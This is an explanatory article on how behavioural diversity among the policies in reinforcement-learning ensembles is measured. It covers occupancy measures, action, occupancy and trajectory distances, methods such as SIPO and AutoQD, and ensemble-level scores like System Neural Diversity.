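# Behavioural diversity in reinforcement-learning ensembles: how it is measured and what it buys

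## What is a policy ensemble, and what does it mean for its members to behave differently?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent may take in each state of the environment. A policy ensemble is a set of policies for the same task, and each policy in it is a member.

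The word "ensemble" is also used more broadly. *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Suganthan and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that combine several value estimates, reward functions, loss functions or training algorithms, as well as methods that combine several policies. Behaviour comes from policies, so behavioural diversity is a difference between policies in the actions they take, the states they visit or the paths they follow. A small example distinguishes it from several other things it is easily confused with.

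### Two corridors

An agent stands at a junction where two equally long corridors, one left and one right, both lead to a goal. The state is the agent's position, which can be the junction, the left corridor or the right corridor. At the junction, the agent has two actions, left and right. Inside a corridor, it can only walk forward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task.

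A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Only two trajectories exist here, one through each corridor. The return is the total reward collected in the episode. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward received $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Without discounting, both trajectories have a return of 1.

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state or state-action pair. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define it as the expected discounted number of visits, which in this example differs only by a scaling factor. They also prove that a policy's expected return depends only on its occupancy measure, because the return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by the number of these visits to it.

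Each episode contains one step at the junction and one in a corridor, so the occupancies are easy to write down:

| Who acts | Junction | Left corridor | Right corridor | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left policy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always-right policy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One coin-flip policy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Ensemble of always-left and always-right, one drawn at random per episode | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

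The bottom two rows are identical. The ensemble's visits are the average of its members' visits. *Keep Various Trajectories* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this relationship. Without a record of which member acted in each episode, no one could tell from a thousand episodes whether they came from one coin-flipping policy or a pair of deterministic ones.

This also holds beyond toy problems. Suppose an ensemble draws one of its policies at random at the start of each episode. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any such ensemble some single memoryless policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) has the same occupancy measure. In each state, this policy takes each action in the same proportion as the ensemble did. The reverse also holds, at least for fixed-length episodes. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy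 Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) contains a proof that a suitable mixture of deterministic policies, with one drawn per episode, reproduces the occupancy of any memoryless policy. So the occupancy of the pooled data cannot show whether the data came from one random policy or an ensemble of different ones.

Trajectories can sometimes distinguish an ensemble from a single policy with the same occupancy. Suppose the corridors rejoin and lead to a second junction, and one member goes left both times while the other goes right both times. The single policy with the same occupancy chooses left or right with equal probability at each junction, so half of its episodes combine a left and a right, which neither member ever does. With only one junction, the ensemble and the single policy produce the same distribution of trajectories.

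Suppose someone blocks the left corridor. The coin-flip policy now fails in half of its episodes until someone retrains it. The owner of the ensemble can run each member once, keep the one that reaches the goal, and succeed every time from then on. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use almost this procedure in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, and motivate it with a walker who remembers several paths through a forest. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe a policy like the coin-flip one. Their training method rewards randomness, so the policy learns to push a puck to its goal by many routes, and some of those routes still work when a barrier appears.

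The difference shows up in the worst case. Let $R_M(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and let $M$ be either "left blocked" or "right blocked". A single policy has to be good on average over its own coin flips, while a set $\Pi$ only has to contain one good member:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M} R_M(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \max_{\Pi}\,\min_{M}\,\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R_M(\pi) = 1.$$

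The expression on the right is Kumar and colleagues' objective. It does not count the trial episodes, and it also overstates the ensemble's advantage in another way. With ten junctions in a row, there are 1,024 routes. A policy that flips a coin at each junction will eventually take every route, but it will take any particular one only about once in 1,024 episodes. An ensemble of two members, each with one fixed route, can repeat those two routes at will, but it is no help if the owner needs one of the other 1,022.

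### Four things that go by the name of diversity

Two policies can have different network weights and still behave the same way. A policy is usually a neural network, and training runs from different random starting points end with different weights. Researchers often rely on this for variety. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (2019) includes independent runs as a comparison method, on the grounds that variation in starting points and experience yields policies that are not exactly the same. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a dissertation on style in video games, also notes that agents with the same reward and algorithm can diverge through random initialisation. This divergence isn't guaranteed, though. Two networks with quite different weights may both go left every time, and reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing its output.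 For this reason, *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) measures diversity by comparing the policies' outputs rather than their weights.

Members can also share the same weights and still behave differently. Kumar and colleagues store all their members in a single network, which takes the member's index as an extra input, and the members take different routes.

**Disagreement between value estimates.** Many algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow each action. Some keep several such estimates, and one common reason is to counteract overestimation by taking the smallest, which has little to do with behaviour. Suppose one member values going left at 0.9 and going right at 0.8, while another values them at 0.6 and 0.1. They disagree about both values, but both go left. If one member's estimates are instead 0.51 for left and 0.50 for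 right, and the other's are 0.50 for left and 0.51 for right, they agree almost perfectly but take opposite corridors. Such disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty, but a poor guide to what the agent will do.

**Randomness inside one policy**, as in the coin-flip case, is usually measured by entropy, which is how spread out a probability distribution is. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that explore copies of the same environment in parallel. It splits the entropy of their pooled state visits into the average entropy of each agent's own visits and a term for how much each agent's visits differ from the pool. In the corridor example, the pooled entropy is 1.5 bits both for two copies of the coin-flip policy and for the always-left and always-right pair. For the two coin-flip copies, all 1.5 bits come from the spread within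 each agent's visits. For the always-left and always-right pair, 1 bit comes from within, because each agent still moves from the junction to a corridor, and 0.5 bits come from the difference between agents.

A score that adds the two parts together therefore doesn't show how much each contributes. For example, the "population diversity" score in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) sums the average randomness of the policies and the average difference between pairs of them, so two identical policies that choose actions by coin flip get a positive score. That may be sensible when the goal is varied training partners, but it would mislead someone who wanted a backup route.

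**Different behaviour between policies.** The remaining case is the pair in which one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. This is behavioural diversity in the strict sense. Both policies score 1, so comparing their returns would not detect it. Whether policies count as different can also depend on whether one compares their actions or their trajectories. Li and colleagues point out that pushing policies towards different actions does not always produce different trajectories. For example, two robots can make different small movements while both going down the left corridor.

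### What people do with an ensemble

The oldest and most common use of an ensemble is gathering training data. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) examines a scheme in which one member acts in each episode, all experience goes into a shared store, and every member learns from all of it. With ten members, nine tenths of the data each member learns from is off-policy, meaning that another policy gathered it. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a leader and several followers. The leader learns from the followers' data after weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the leader's policy to its probability under the follower's.

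Reweighting reduces the effective sample size of a follower's data, and the loss grows as the follower's behaviour moves further from the leader's. Suppose the leader goes left at the corridor junction 90% of the time. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 100 decisions from a follower that goes left 80% of the time count as much as about 94 of the leader's own, while 100 from a follower that flips a coin count as much as about 61. Members that gather data therefore need to reach new places while behaving enough like the learner for it to use their data.

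Aggregation combines the members' actions into one decision at every step. Lin and colleagues take a majority vote when the actions are discrete and an average when they are continuous, such as motor commands. Aggregation helps when members make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel. It doesn't benefit from members choosing different routes, which may even make the combined decision worse. For example, if one member steers 30 degrees left towards one corridor and the other steers 30 degrees right towards another, the average drives straight into the wall between them.

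Selection picks one member to act, usually after trying several, as with the blocked corridor. Its success depends on whether at least one member still works after the change, which in turn depends on the members differing in the respect that the change affects. Their average quality and their average distance from one another hardly matter. Two members that differ only in how fast they take the left corridor are both useless once it is blocked.

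The remaining use is to show the members to a person and let that person choose. If the left corridor runs past a sleeping child, the householder cares which way the robot goes, even though both corridors earn the same reward. For this use, the members must differ in ways that a person can see and has an opinion about. People can be good at seeing such differences. Lin's dissertation mentions Go, where observers recognise individual styles among players with similar ratings. But a formula can also give a large difference between two walking robots whose joint torques differ in timing, even when their walks look the same to a viewer.

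### Robust to what?

Arguments for ensembles often appeal to robustness, which means maintaining performance when something differs from training. The term is vague unless we specify what differs.

The change may be in the state: the environment works as before, but the agent is somewhere it has never been. If the always-left policy learned only from its own episodes, its behaviour is unpredictable when it is placed halfway down the right corridor, where the coin-flip policy has been many times. Specialisation can therefore make each member more fragile in unfamiliar states, unless the members share their data.

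The change may be in the dynamics (the rules that determine what follows from an action) or in the agent's own body. Kumar and colleagues test simulated walking and running robots with an obstacle in the way, a brief force on a joint, or motors that stop working for a while. The blocked corridor is also a change of this kind. An ensemble is in a much better position if its owner can run each member for one trial episode after the change than if it has to succeed at the first attempt.

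The right behaviour may also depend on other agents. When an agent and a stranger walk towards each other and have to pass, the correct side depends on the stranger's habits. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* uses the members of an ensemble as practice partners for a separate agent, which then has to cooperate with humans it has never met. The members never meet those humans themselves, but they need to cover the range of habits that real partners have, including clumsy ones.

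### Ensembles and teams

In all of these cases the members are alternatives. Each could do the task alone, and even under aggregation only one action reaches the environment at each step. In a team, the members act together, and the task may require them to behave differently. Suppose each corridor ends in a door, and the reward arrives only if two robots hold both doors open at once. An always-left robot and an always-right robot now earn 1 together, while two always-left robots earn nothing, and no robot can earn the reward alone.

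The literature does not use separate names for sets of alternative policies and teams of agents that act together. Song and colleagues count both single-agent and multi-agent methods as ensemble reinforcement learning, and several diversity measures come from work on teams. Bettini and colleagues, who designed one of these measures, say explicitly that they consider agents acting concurrently in a team and do not train sets of alternatives. Their measure can still be computed for alternatives, because it only needs policies that accept the same observations and choose among the same actions. But they compare policies on observations collected while the whole team runs, and an ensemble of alternatives has no such common run. The member that always goes left never enters the right corridor, so anyone comparing it with another member must first decide whose states to use.

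## How can the difference between two policies be measured?

A pairwise distance assigns a single number to two policies, which is small when they behave alike. Researchers use several such distances, and for the same pair of policies, one can be small while another is large. Two ten-step examples show how this happens.

In the fork case, the agent chooses a corridor at the junction on its first step and walks down it for the other nine. Policy A goes left with probability 0.9 and policy B with probability 0.1, but both walk forward inside either corridor. In the button case, a machine has a red and a green button that do the same thing. Policy A always presses red, and policy B always presses green.

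The simplest way to compare two probability distributions is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The answer depends on which distributions one compares:

| What total variation compares | Fork | Buttons |
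|---|---|---|
| Actions in the same state, averaged over the ten steps | 0.08 | 1 |
| States visited | 0.72 | 0 |
| State-action pairs visited | 0.80 | 1 |
| Whole sequences of states | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whole sequences of states and actions | 0.80 | 1 |

The measured difference between two policies depends on what is compared. Suppose policies A and B each spend one step at a fork and then nine in the left or right corridor. A goes left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and they act identically in the corridors. The total variation distance between their action probabilities is 0.8 at the fork and 0 in the corridors, so the mean over ten steps is 0.08. Comparing how much time they spend in each place gives a distance of 0.72, because A spends 10% of its time at the fork, 81% in the left corridor and 9% in the right, while B spends 10%, 9% and 81%. Comparing the probabilities of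 their left and right trajectories gives 0.8.

For episodes of $T$ steps, these quantities always come in the same order:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{states visited}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\text{trajectories}) \;\le\; T \times \text{mean action TV},$$

as long as the mean runs over states that one of the two policies visits. A small action distance therefore rules out a large difference in behaviour only when it is small compared with $1/T$. There is no guarantee in the other direction. In the button case, the action distance is as large as it can be and both policies visit the same states.

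### Comparing actions

An action distance puts both policies in the same state, compares the probabilities they give to each action, and averages over states. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, write the whole family as

$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\,d\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a distribution over states and $d$ compares two action distributions. This is the cheapest kind of distance, because it needs only a stock of states and the two policies' outputs in them.

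With total variation as $d$, any two distinct actions are equally different. The KL divergence, $\sum_a \pi_1(a)\log\big(\pi_1(a)/\pi_2(a)\big)$, measures how surprising the first policy's actions would be to someone who expected the second. At the fork, it is about 1.76. Its value depends on the order of the policies. Between a 90/10 policy and a coin-flip policy, it is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. It is also infinite whenever the first policy takes an action that the second never takes, so it cannot rank pairs of deterministic policies. One advantage of KL is that, if the states come from the first policy's own episodes, the sum of the action divergences over an episode equals the divergence between whole trajectories.

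The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes into account how far apart actions are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose one robot always steers 1 degree left and another always steers 1 degree right. The total variation is 1, the KL divergence is infinite and the Wasserstein distance is 2 degrees. If they steer 30 degrees each way instead, the Wasserstein distance rises to 60 degrees and the other two measures don't change.

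None of these distances accounts for the effects of actions. Fu and colleagues give an example from a simulated football game, in which an idle player at the back tries arbitrary actions while the others attack. Two teams could differ greatly in that player's actions yet play identical football. Fu and colleagues also trained sets of four football policies one after another, rewarding each for differing from the earlier ones, and counted the distinct strategies in each set. Rewarding a distance between states produced an average of 3.0 strategies in each of three scenarios. Rewarding an action-based measure closely related to KL produced 2.7 in a scenario with three attackers, 2.3 in a counterattack and 1.7 at a corner kick. With three training runs per figure, the gap in the first scenario is weak evidence of a difference. But the two larger gaps come from the scenarios in which the policy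 controls all eleven players, where more actions can leave the play unchanged.

### The choice of states

Action distance depends on $q$, the distribution over states, and changing $q$ can change the result more than changing $d$. In the fork case, the distance between A and B is 0.8 if $q$ includes only the fork, 0.08 if it covers the states they visit, and 0.04 if it weights all 19 positions on the map equally.

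Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to settle this question for the opposite purpose to that of an ensemble builder. They treat differences between training runs as a fault. A developer who changes a reward and sees a new gait cannot tell whether the change caused it, if repeated runs with the old reward already produce different gaits. They therefore define the inconsistency of a training algorithm as

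$$\mathcal{V}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\Big],$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ come from independent runs and $\mu$ is the average occupancy of the policies that the algorithm produces. In practice, they run ten trained policies, pool the states these visit, and compare every pair of policies on the pooled states.

They reject a fixed set of states because the states a robot reaches are part of its behaviour. A fixed set may include many states that no trained policy reaches, and disagreement there would not matter in use. Without a fixed set, however, two algorithms are compared on different states, so a lower value for one partly reflects which states its policies reach.

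Pooling states does not help with the always-left and always-right policies, which never enter each other's corridors. Their action distance on the pooled states is 0.1 if each would walk forward in the other's corridor and 1 if each would turn back. Each policy's behaviour from the start of an episode is the same in both cases.

To reduce $\mathcal{V}$, Hussing and colleagues control how sharply a policy responds to its value estimates. Their policies choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the estimated return and $\alpha$ is a temperature. In the earlier example, one member valued left at 0.51 and right at 0.50, and the other valued left at 0.50 and right at 0.51. At a temperature of 0.001, each takes the corridor it values more almost every time, and their KL divergence is about 10. At 0.1, the first goes left 52.5% of the time and the second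 47.5%, and the divergence is 0.005. Hussing and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most $2\kappa$ if the temperature is at least $1/\kappa$ times the largest disagreement between the two runs' estimates. A single run has no access to the other runs, so their method uses the disagreement between two value networks within the run instead.

On 18 simulated control tasks, Hussing and colleagues' method cut the divergence between runs by about a hundredfold with little loss of return when they set it well. The strongest settings reduced the return by roughly 5% with one base algorithm and over 10% with another. The policies draw actions from normal distributions, and for two with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the KL divergence is $(m_1-m_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. Making both policies more random by multiplying $\sigma$ by ten would therefore also cut the divergence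 a hundredfold, even if their average actions stayed as far apart. Hussing and colleagues checked for this by measuring the distance between the actions in actual episodes, which also fell substantially. In a running task, three ordinary runs began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three runs with the new method all began with the same wide jump. The paper leaves open when differences between runs are worth keeping.

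### Comparing where policies go

An occupancy distance compares two policies' distributions of visits, $D(\pi_1,\pi_2)=d(\rho_1,\rho_2)$, where $\rho$ is a policy's occupancy measure. Estimating it requires running both policies, but doesn't require knowing what either would do in states it never reaches.

Whether $\rho$ counts states or state-action pairs decides the button case. The distance is 0 with states alone and 1 with pairs. Including the actions has a theoretical attraction, as Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, explain. One can recover a memoryless policy from its state-action occupancy:

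$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

So two such policies with the same state-action occupancy can differ only in states they never reach. Two with different occupancies may still look the same to a viewer, as in the buttons example.

Real robots have continuous states, which have to be grouped before visits can be counted. Feiden and Garcke scatter reference points over the space of state-action pairs, run a policy for one episode, and describe the policy by the share of its steps that falls nearest to each point. They used these descriptions in a quality-diversity search on four walking and maze tasks. Judged by the best policy found, the descriptions were competitive with descriptors designed for each task. They beat the best existing general-purpose descriptor on one task and matched it on the other three.

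When a policy is random, a single episode gives a noisy estimate of how much it differs from another. Two episodes of policy A from the fork case go down different corridors 18% of the time, which makes A appear very different from itself. An episode of A and an episode of B also go down the same corridor 18% of the time, which makes the two policies appear identical. Averaging over many episodes solves this problem.

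An occupancy measure leaves out the order of events, and collecting more data cannot restore it. For example, a robot that walks clockwise round a block and one that walks anticlockwise spend equal time at every position, so their state occupancies are the same if the state records only position.

Total variation between occupancies also cannot rank how different policies are when they share no states. Fu and colleagues describe three routes across a grid, where the first two stay near the top edge and the third lies further away. The first route shares no states with either of the others, so its total variation distance to both is the same, even though the second route is closer to it on the grid.

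### Comparing whole trajectories

Comparing distributions over complete trajectories keeps the order of events, but total variation is rarely practical for this. In a continuous environment, no two episodes are identical, so two batches from the same policy would share no trajectories and have an apparent distance of 1. The true distance also rises with episode length. Suppose an episode contains 100 forks, and one policy goes left at each with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. The distance between their action distributions at each fork is only 0.1, but the distance between their trajectory distributions is about 0.7.

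Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the problem of trajectories that never repeat by giving partial credit for similarity. It requires a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two items are, such as $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$. The items can be states, state-action pairs or whole trajectories. The first two terms measure how similar each policy's samples are to one another, and the third how similar they are to the other policy's. If the two policies behave identically, the terms cancel, however random the policies are. One needs a batch of episodes from each policy and a comparison of every pair of items.

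The kernel is the weak point. All distances shrink towards zero if its width $\sigma$ is very small, because hardly any two trajectories count as similar, or very large, because they all do. A kernel that compares trajectories step by step can also assign a large distance to two walks that are identical except that one starts half a second later.

Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, summarise a trajectory by its path signature, a list of numbers that depend on which changes came before which. They treat the trajectory as a path $X$ with several coordinates, one of which is time. For coordinates $i_1,\dots,i_n$, the signature contains

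$$s_{i_1\dots i_n}=\int_{0<u_1<\dots<u_n<1}\dot X^{i_1}(u_1)\cdots\dot X^{i_n}(u_n)\,du_1\cdots du_n,$$

where the dot means rate of change. With one coordinate, the integral is the net change in that coordinate from start to finish. With two, it adds up movement in the second coordinate weighted by how far the first has already moved. For the robots walking round a block of side 1, the net changes are all zero. But the two-coordinate term for east then north is $+1$ for the anticlockwise walk and $-1$ for the clockwise one.

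The distance between two policies is the Euclidean distance between their average signatures, each estimated from a few episodes. The full signature is infinitely long, and two random processes have the same distribution if and only if their average full signatures agree. In practice one truncates it at some depth $n$, which loses any differences that appear only in deeper terms. For a path with $d$ coordinates besides time, the truncated signature has $\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d+1)^i$ entries. At depth 3, that is 155 numbers for balancing a pole on a cart, which takes four coordinates, and 6,174 for a robot with 17 coordinates. Feiden and colleagues tried the method only on the pole task and call their evidence anecdotal.

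### Distance between states

Fu and colleagues argue that people judge behaviour by how far apart the visited states are, and that a good measure should use this distance directly. They propose

$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\gamma}\big[g\big(d(s,s')\big)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between states, $g$ rescales it, and $\gamma$ is a rule for pairing the states that one policy visits with those that the other visits. Choosing the pairing with the lowest cost gives a Wasserstein distance. If the corridors in the fork case run parallel and a metre apart, this distance is 0.72 metres. If they are 100 metres apart, it is 72 metres, while the total variation between occupancies is 0.72 in both cases.

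Their main example is a five-by-five grid in which the agent walks from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one in eight moves. Two policies zigzag close to the diagonal, and a third follows the top edge and then the right one. Fu and colleagues expect a human to call the zigzags similar and the edge route different. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Two zigzags | Zigzag and edge route |
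|---|---|---|
| Expected judgement of a human | small | large |
| Action KL | infinite | infinite |
| Share of visited states with different actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Euclidean distance between the lists of positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Wasserstein distance between visited states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The two zigzags differ more under the action measure than one zigzag and the edge route do, which is the reverse of the expected order. The zigzags keep meeting on the diagonal and leaving it in opposite directions, so they take different actions in half of the states they visit. The zigzag and the edge route take different actions only at the start.

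The 1/8 depends on what each policy would do in states it never visits. The zigzag policy is never on the top edge after its first step, so its behaviour doesn't settle what it would do there. Fu and colleagues assume that each policy would act like the other in states that only the other visits. If the two policies instead disagreed wherever both moves are possible, the share would be 11/16 and the expected order would return. The example shows that action distances can be misleading, but this is partly because it compares policies in states they don't visit. The "human" row also reflects the researchers' own intuition, since they report no survey of observers.

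Their contrast between state distance and occupancy distance is also too sharp. They count MMD among the occupancy measures, which they say ignore the distance between states, but an MMD with the kernel given above does depend on that distance, up to a few times the width $\sigma$. It differs from the Wasserstein distance mainly beyond that range, where the kernel is practically zero and all states count as equally far apart, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as states get farther apart.

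Fu and colleagues built two versions of their measure into a training method called SIPO (State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization). SIPO trains policies one at a time and requires each to be at least a distance $\delta$ from all the earlier ones. They prove that SIPO achieves at least the same total return as training all the policies jointly if SIPO's required distance is halved. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which KL doesn't satisfy. The inequality guarantees that two policies within $\delta/2$ of a third are within $\delta$ of each other.

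One version of SIPO doesn't satisfy it either. This version uses only the cross term of the MMD, so that $D=-\mathbb{E}\,k(s,s')$, and drops the two terms that correct for randomness within each policy. In the two-step corridor task from the previous section, with a kernel that equals 1 for the same position and 0 otherwise, the coin-flip policy scores $-3/8$ against both always-left and an exact copy of itself. The Wasserstein version avoids this flaw in principle, although SIPO approximates the distance with a neural network.

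Both versions of SIPO worked in practice. The Wasserstein version produced four simulated humanoid runners whose joint torques differed by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.53 for RSPO, an earlier method that rewards different actions. Training did not use joint torques to measure diversity. SIPO's runners also earned more than twice as much reward as RSPO's, but about 29% less than runners trained without any demand for diversity. In football, a set of ten SIPO policies used 5.7 distinct passing routes on average, compared with 3.7 for a method that uses MMD between visited states and 2.3 for RSPO.

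One objection to this measure is that someone has to choose $d$. A humanoid's state includes positions, speeds and joint angles, and Euclidean distance combines differences in all of them, counting a metre the same as a radian. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure fails when the state contains many features irrelevant to the behaviour of interest, since policies can then differ in those features alone. They excluded such features. In football, for example, they compared only the positions and speeds of the attackers and the ball.

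They tested whether this selection was necessary. In the three-attacker scenario, the Wasserstein version still found 3.0 strategies when it received all 115 numbers that describe the game, or the selected numbers plus random noise. The noise test is easy, though, because noise has the same distribution whatever the policy does, so it can't help distinguish policies. Irrelevant features that the policy can control are a harder test. If the idle footballer wandered round the back of the pitch instead of standing still, a state distance that included his position would reward the wandering.

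### Choosing features, or learning them

Many researchers choose explicitly which differences count by comparing policies with a behaviour descriptor $b(\pi)$ and the distance $\|b(\pi_1)-b(\pi_2)\|$. For a walking robot, $b$ might be the share of time each foot touches the ground. For a maze, it might be the final position. A few episodes are enough to estimate $b$. If the descriptor leaves out actions, the distance is zero in the button case. It is also zero for policies that differ only in ways the designer didn't think of.

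Successor features are a closely related choice. They are the expected discounted totals of some features $\phi$ along a policy's path:

$$\psi^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad D(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\|\psi^{\pi_1}-\psi^{\pi_2}\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r=w\cdot\phi$, then the two policies' returns differ by exactly $w\cdot(\psi^{\pi_1}-\psi^{\pi_2})$. Two policies at distance zero therefore earn the same return under every such reward, which is a more concrete guarantee than most distances provide. Measuring the distance requires episodes from each policy, or a network trained to predict $\psi^\pi$.

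Successor features are averages, so very different policies can have similar ones. If the only feature is sideways position, with $-1$ for the left corridor and $+1$ for the right, the coin-flip policy has the same average as a policy that walks straight ahead. Adding features can remove this problem. With one feature for each state-action pair, $\psi$ is the occupancy measure, apart from a scaling factor. Fu and colleagues tried a successor-feature method, DOMiNO, on the humanoid, with the robot's state as the features, and found a torque difference of only 0.01. They used their own reimplementation of a competing method, so the result is weak evidence against successor features in general.

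Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, use a large number of random features to avoid choosing any by hand, and then compress them into a short descriptor. They first join the state and action into one list of numbers, $[s;a]$, and compute $D$ features from it:

$$\phi(s,a)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\big[\cos(w_1^{\top}[s;a]+c_1),\;\dots,\;\cos(w_D^{\top}[s;a]+c_D)\big].$$

AutoQD draws the weights $w_i$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$ and the offsets $c_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. It draws them once and never trains them. It then takes the discounted average of the features over a policy's episodes, which gives $1-\gamma$ times the policy's successor features for $\phi$.

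The Euclidean distance between two of these averages approximates the MMD between the policies' state-action occupancies. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the approximation improves with more episodes and more features, and that the number of features needed grows only in proportion to the length of $[s;a]$. Very random environments may still require many episodes per policy.

The averages have too many dimensions for a quality-diversity search to use directly. The search divides each dimension of the descriptor into intervals and keeps the best policy in each cell, so with ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and ten give 10 billion. AutoQD therefore uses principal component analysis to identify the few directions in which the policies found so far vary most. It gives more weight to policies with higher returns, so that the descriptor captures differences among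 policies that walk well more than differences among those that fall over. It then rescales each direction so that most policies lie between $-1$ and 1. As the search finds new policies, AutoQD periodically repeats the analysis and updates the descriptor. Two policies that were close under one version of the descriptor can therefore be far apart under the next.

On six simulated robot tasks, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD, which doesn't use hand-designed descriptors, with a search that does. AutoQD's policies scored higher even when they sorted both sets of policies into cells by the hand-designed descriptors and added up the returns.

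Because $\phi$ includes the action, the two buttons still count as different behaviour, and the kernel width $\sigma$ determines how different they are. If the state never changes and the buttons have the codes 0 and 1, the MMD is 0.89 with a width of 1 and 0.10 with a width of 10. Compression also favours whatever varies most among the successful policies, which may not be what a person would call a different behaviour. With a two-legged walker, AutoQD put too much weight on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. With a running robot, it filled many cells with policies that slid forward, most of them slowly, using slightly different small joint movements.

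## How are the differences combined into one score for an ensemble?

A distance measures how differently two policies behave, but an ensemble of ten members has 45 pairs. Comparing the diversity of two ensembles requires combining each ensemble's distances into a single number. The common scores differ most in how they respond to a clone (a new member that behaves exactly like an existing one), to a growing ensemble, and to a member that behaves unusually but fails at the task.

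### Averaging the distances

The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance:

$$\bar D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

System Neural Diversity (SND), which Bettini and colleagues designed for teams of robots, is this average with $d$ set to the Wasserstein distance between two policies' action distributions, averaged over observations from the team's runs. For normal distributions that are independent in each action dimension, the Wasserstein distance is exactly $\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, so it can be calculated without sampling actions.

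Bettini and colleagues prove two properties. If every pair of members is a distance $x$ apart, SND equals $x$ however many members there are. And if $n$ members form $c$ equally large groups, identical within a group and $x$ apart between groups, then

$$\mathrm{SND}=x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)}.$$

The mean pairwise distance falls as clones join the ensemble and rises with the number of distinct groups. For two equal groups of clones separated by a distance $x$, the mean is $x$ with two members and $2x/3$ with four, and it approaches $x/2$ as the groups grow.

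As a team grows, SND behaves differently from Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE), which Balch proposed in 2000. HSE groups robots whose behavioural distance is below a threshold, computes the entropy of the group sizes, and adds this up over all thresholds. The two measures were compared in a simulation where robots learned to drive to assigned goals. When the team grew from two robots to eight, each with its own goal, SND changed little, from 1.51 to 1.43, while HSE rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When the growing team shared two goals, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 and HSE rose from 1.49 to 1.91.

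Bettini and colleagues call the two measures complementary, and which is better depends on the use. If an ensemble's owner wants spare routes, a third route is useful even though it doesn't raise SND, and a second copy of an old route is harmless even though it can lower SND. The result about clones also holds only for groups of equal size. For example, three always-left policies and one always-right policy have a mean distance of 0.5, and adding another always-right policy raises it to 0.6.

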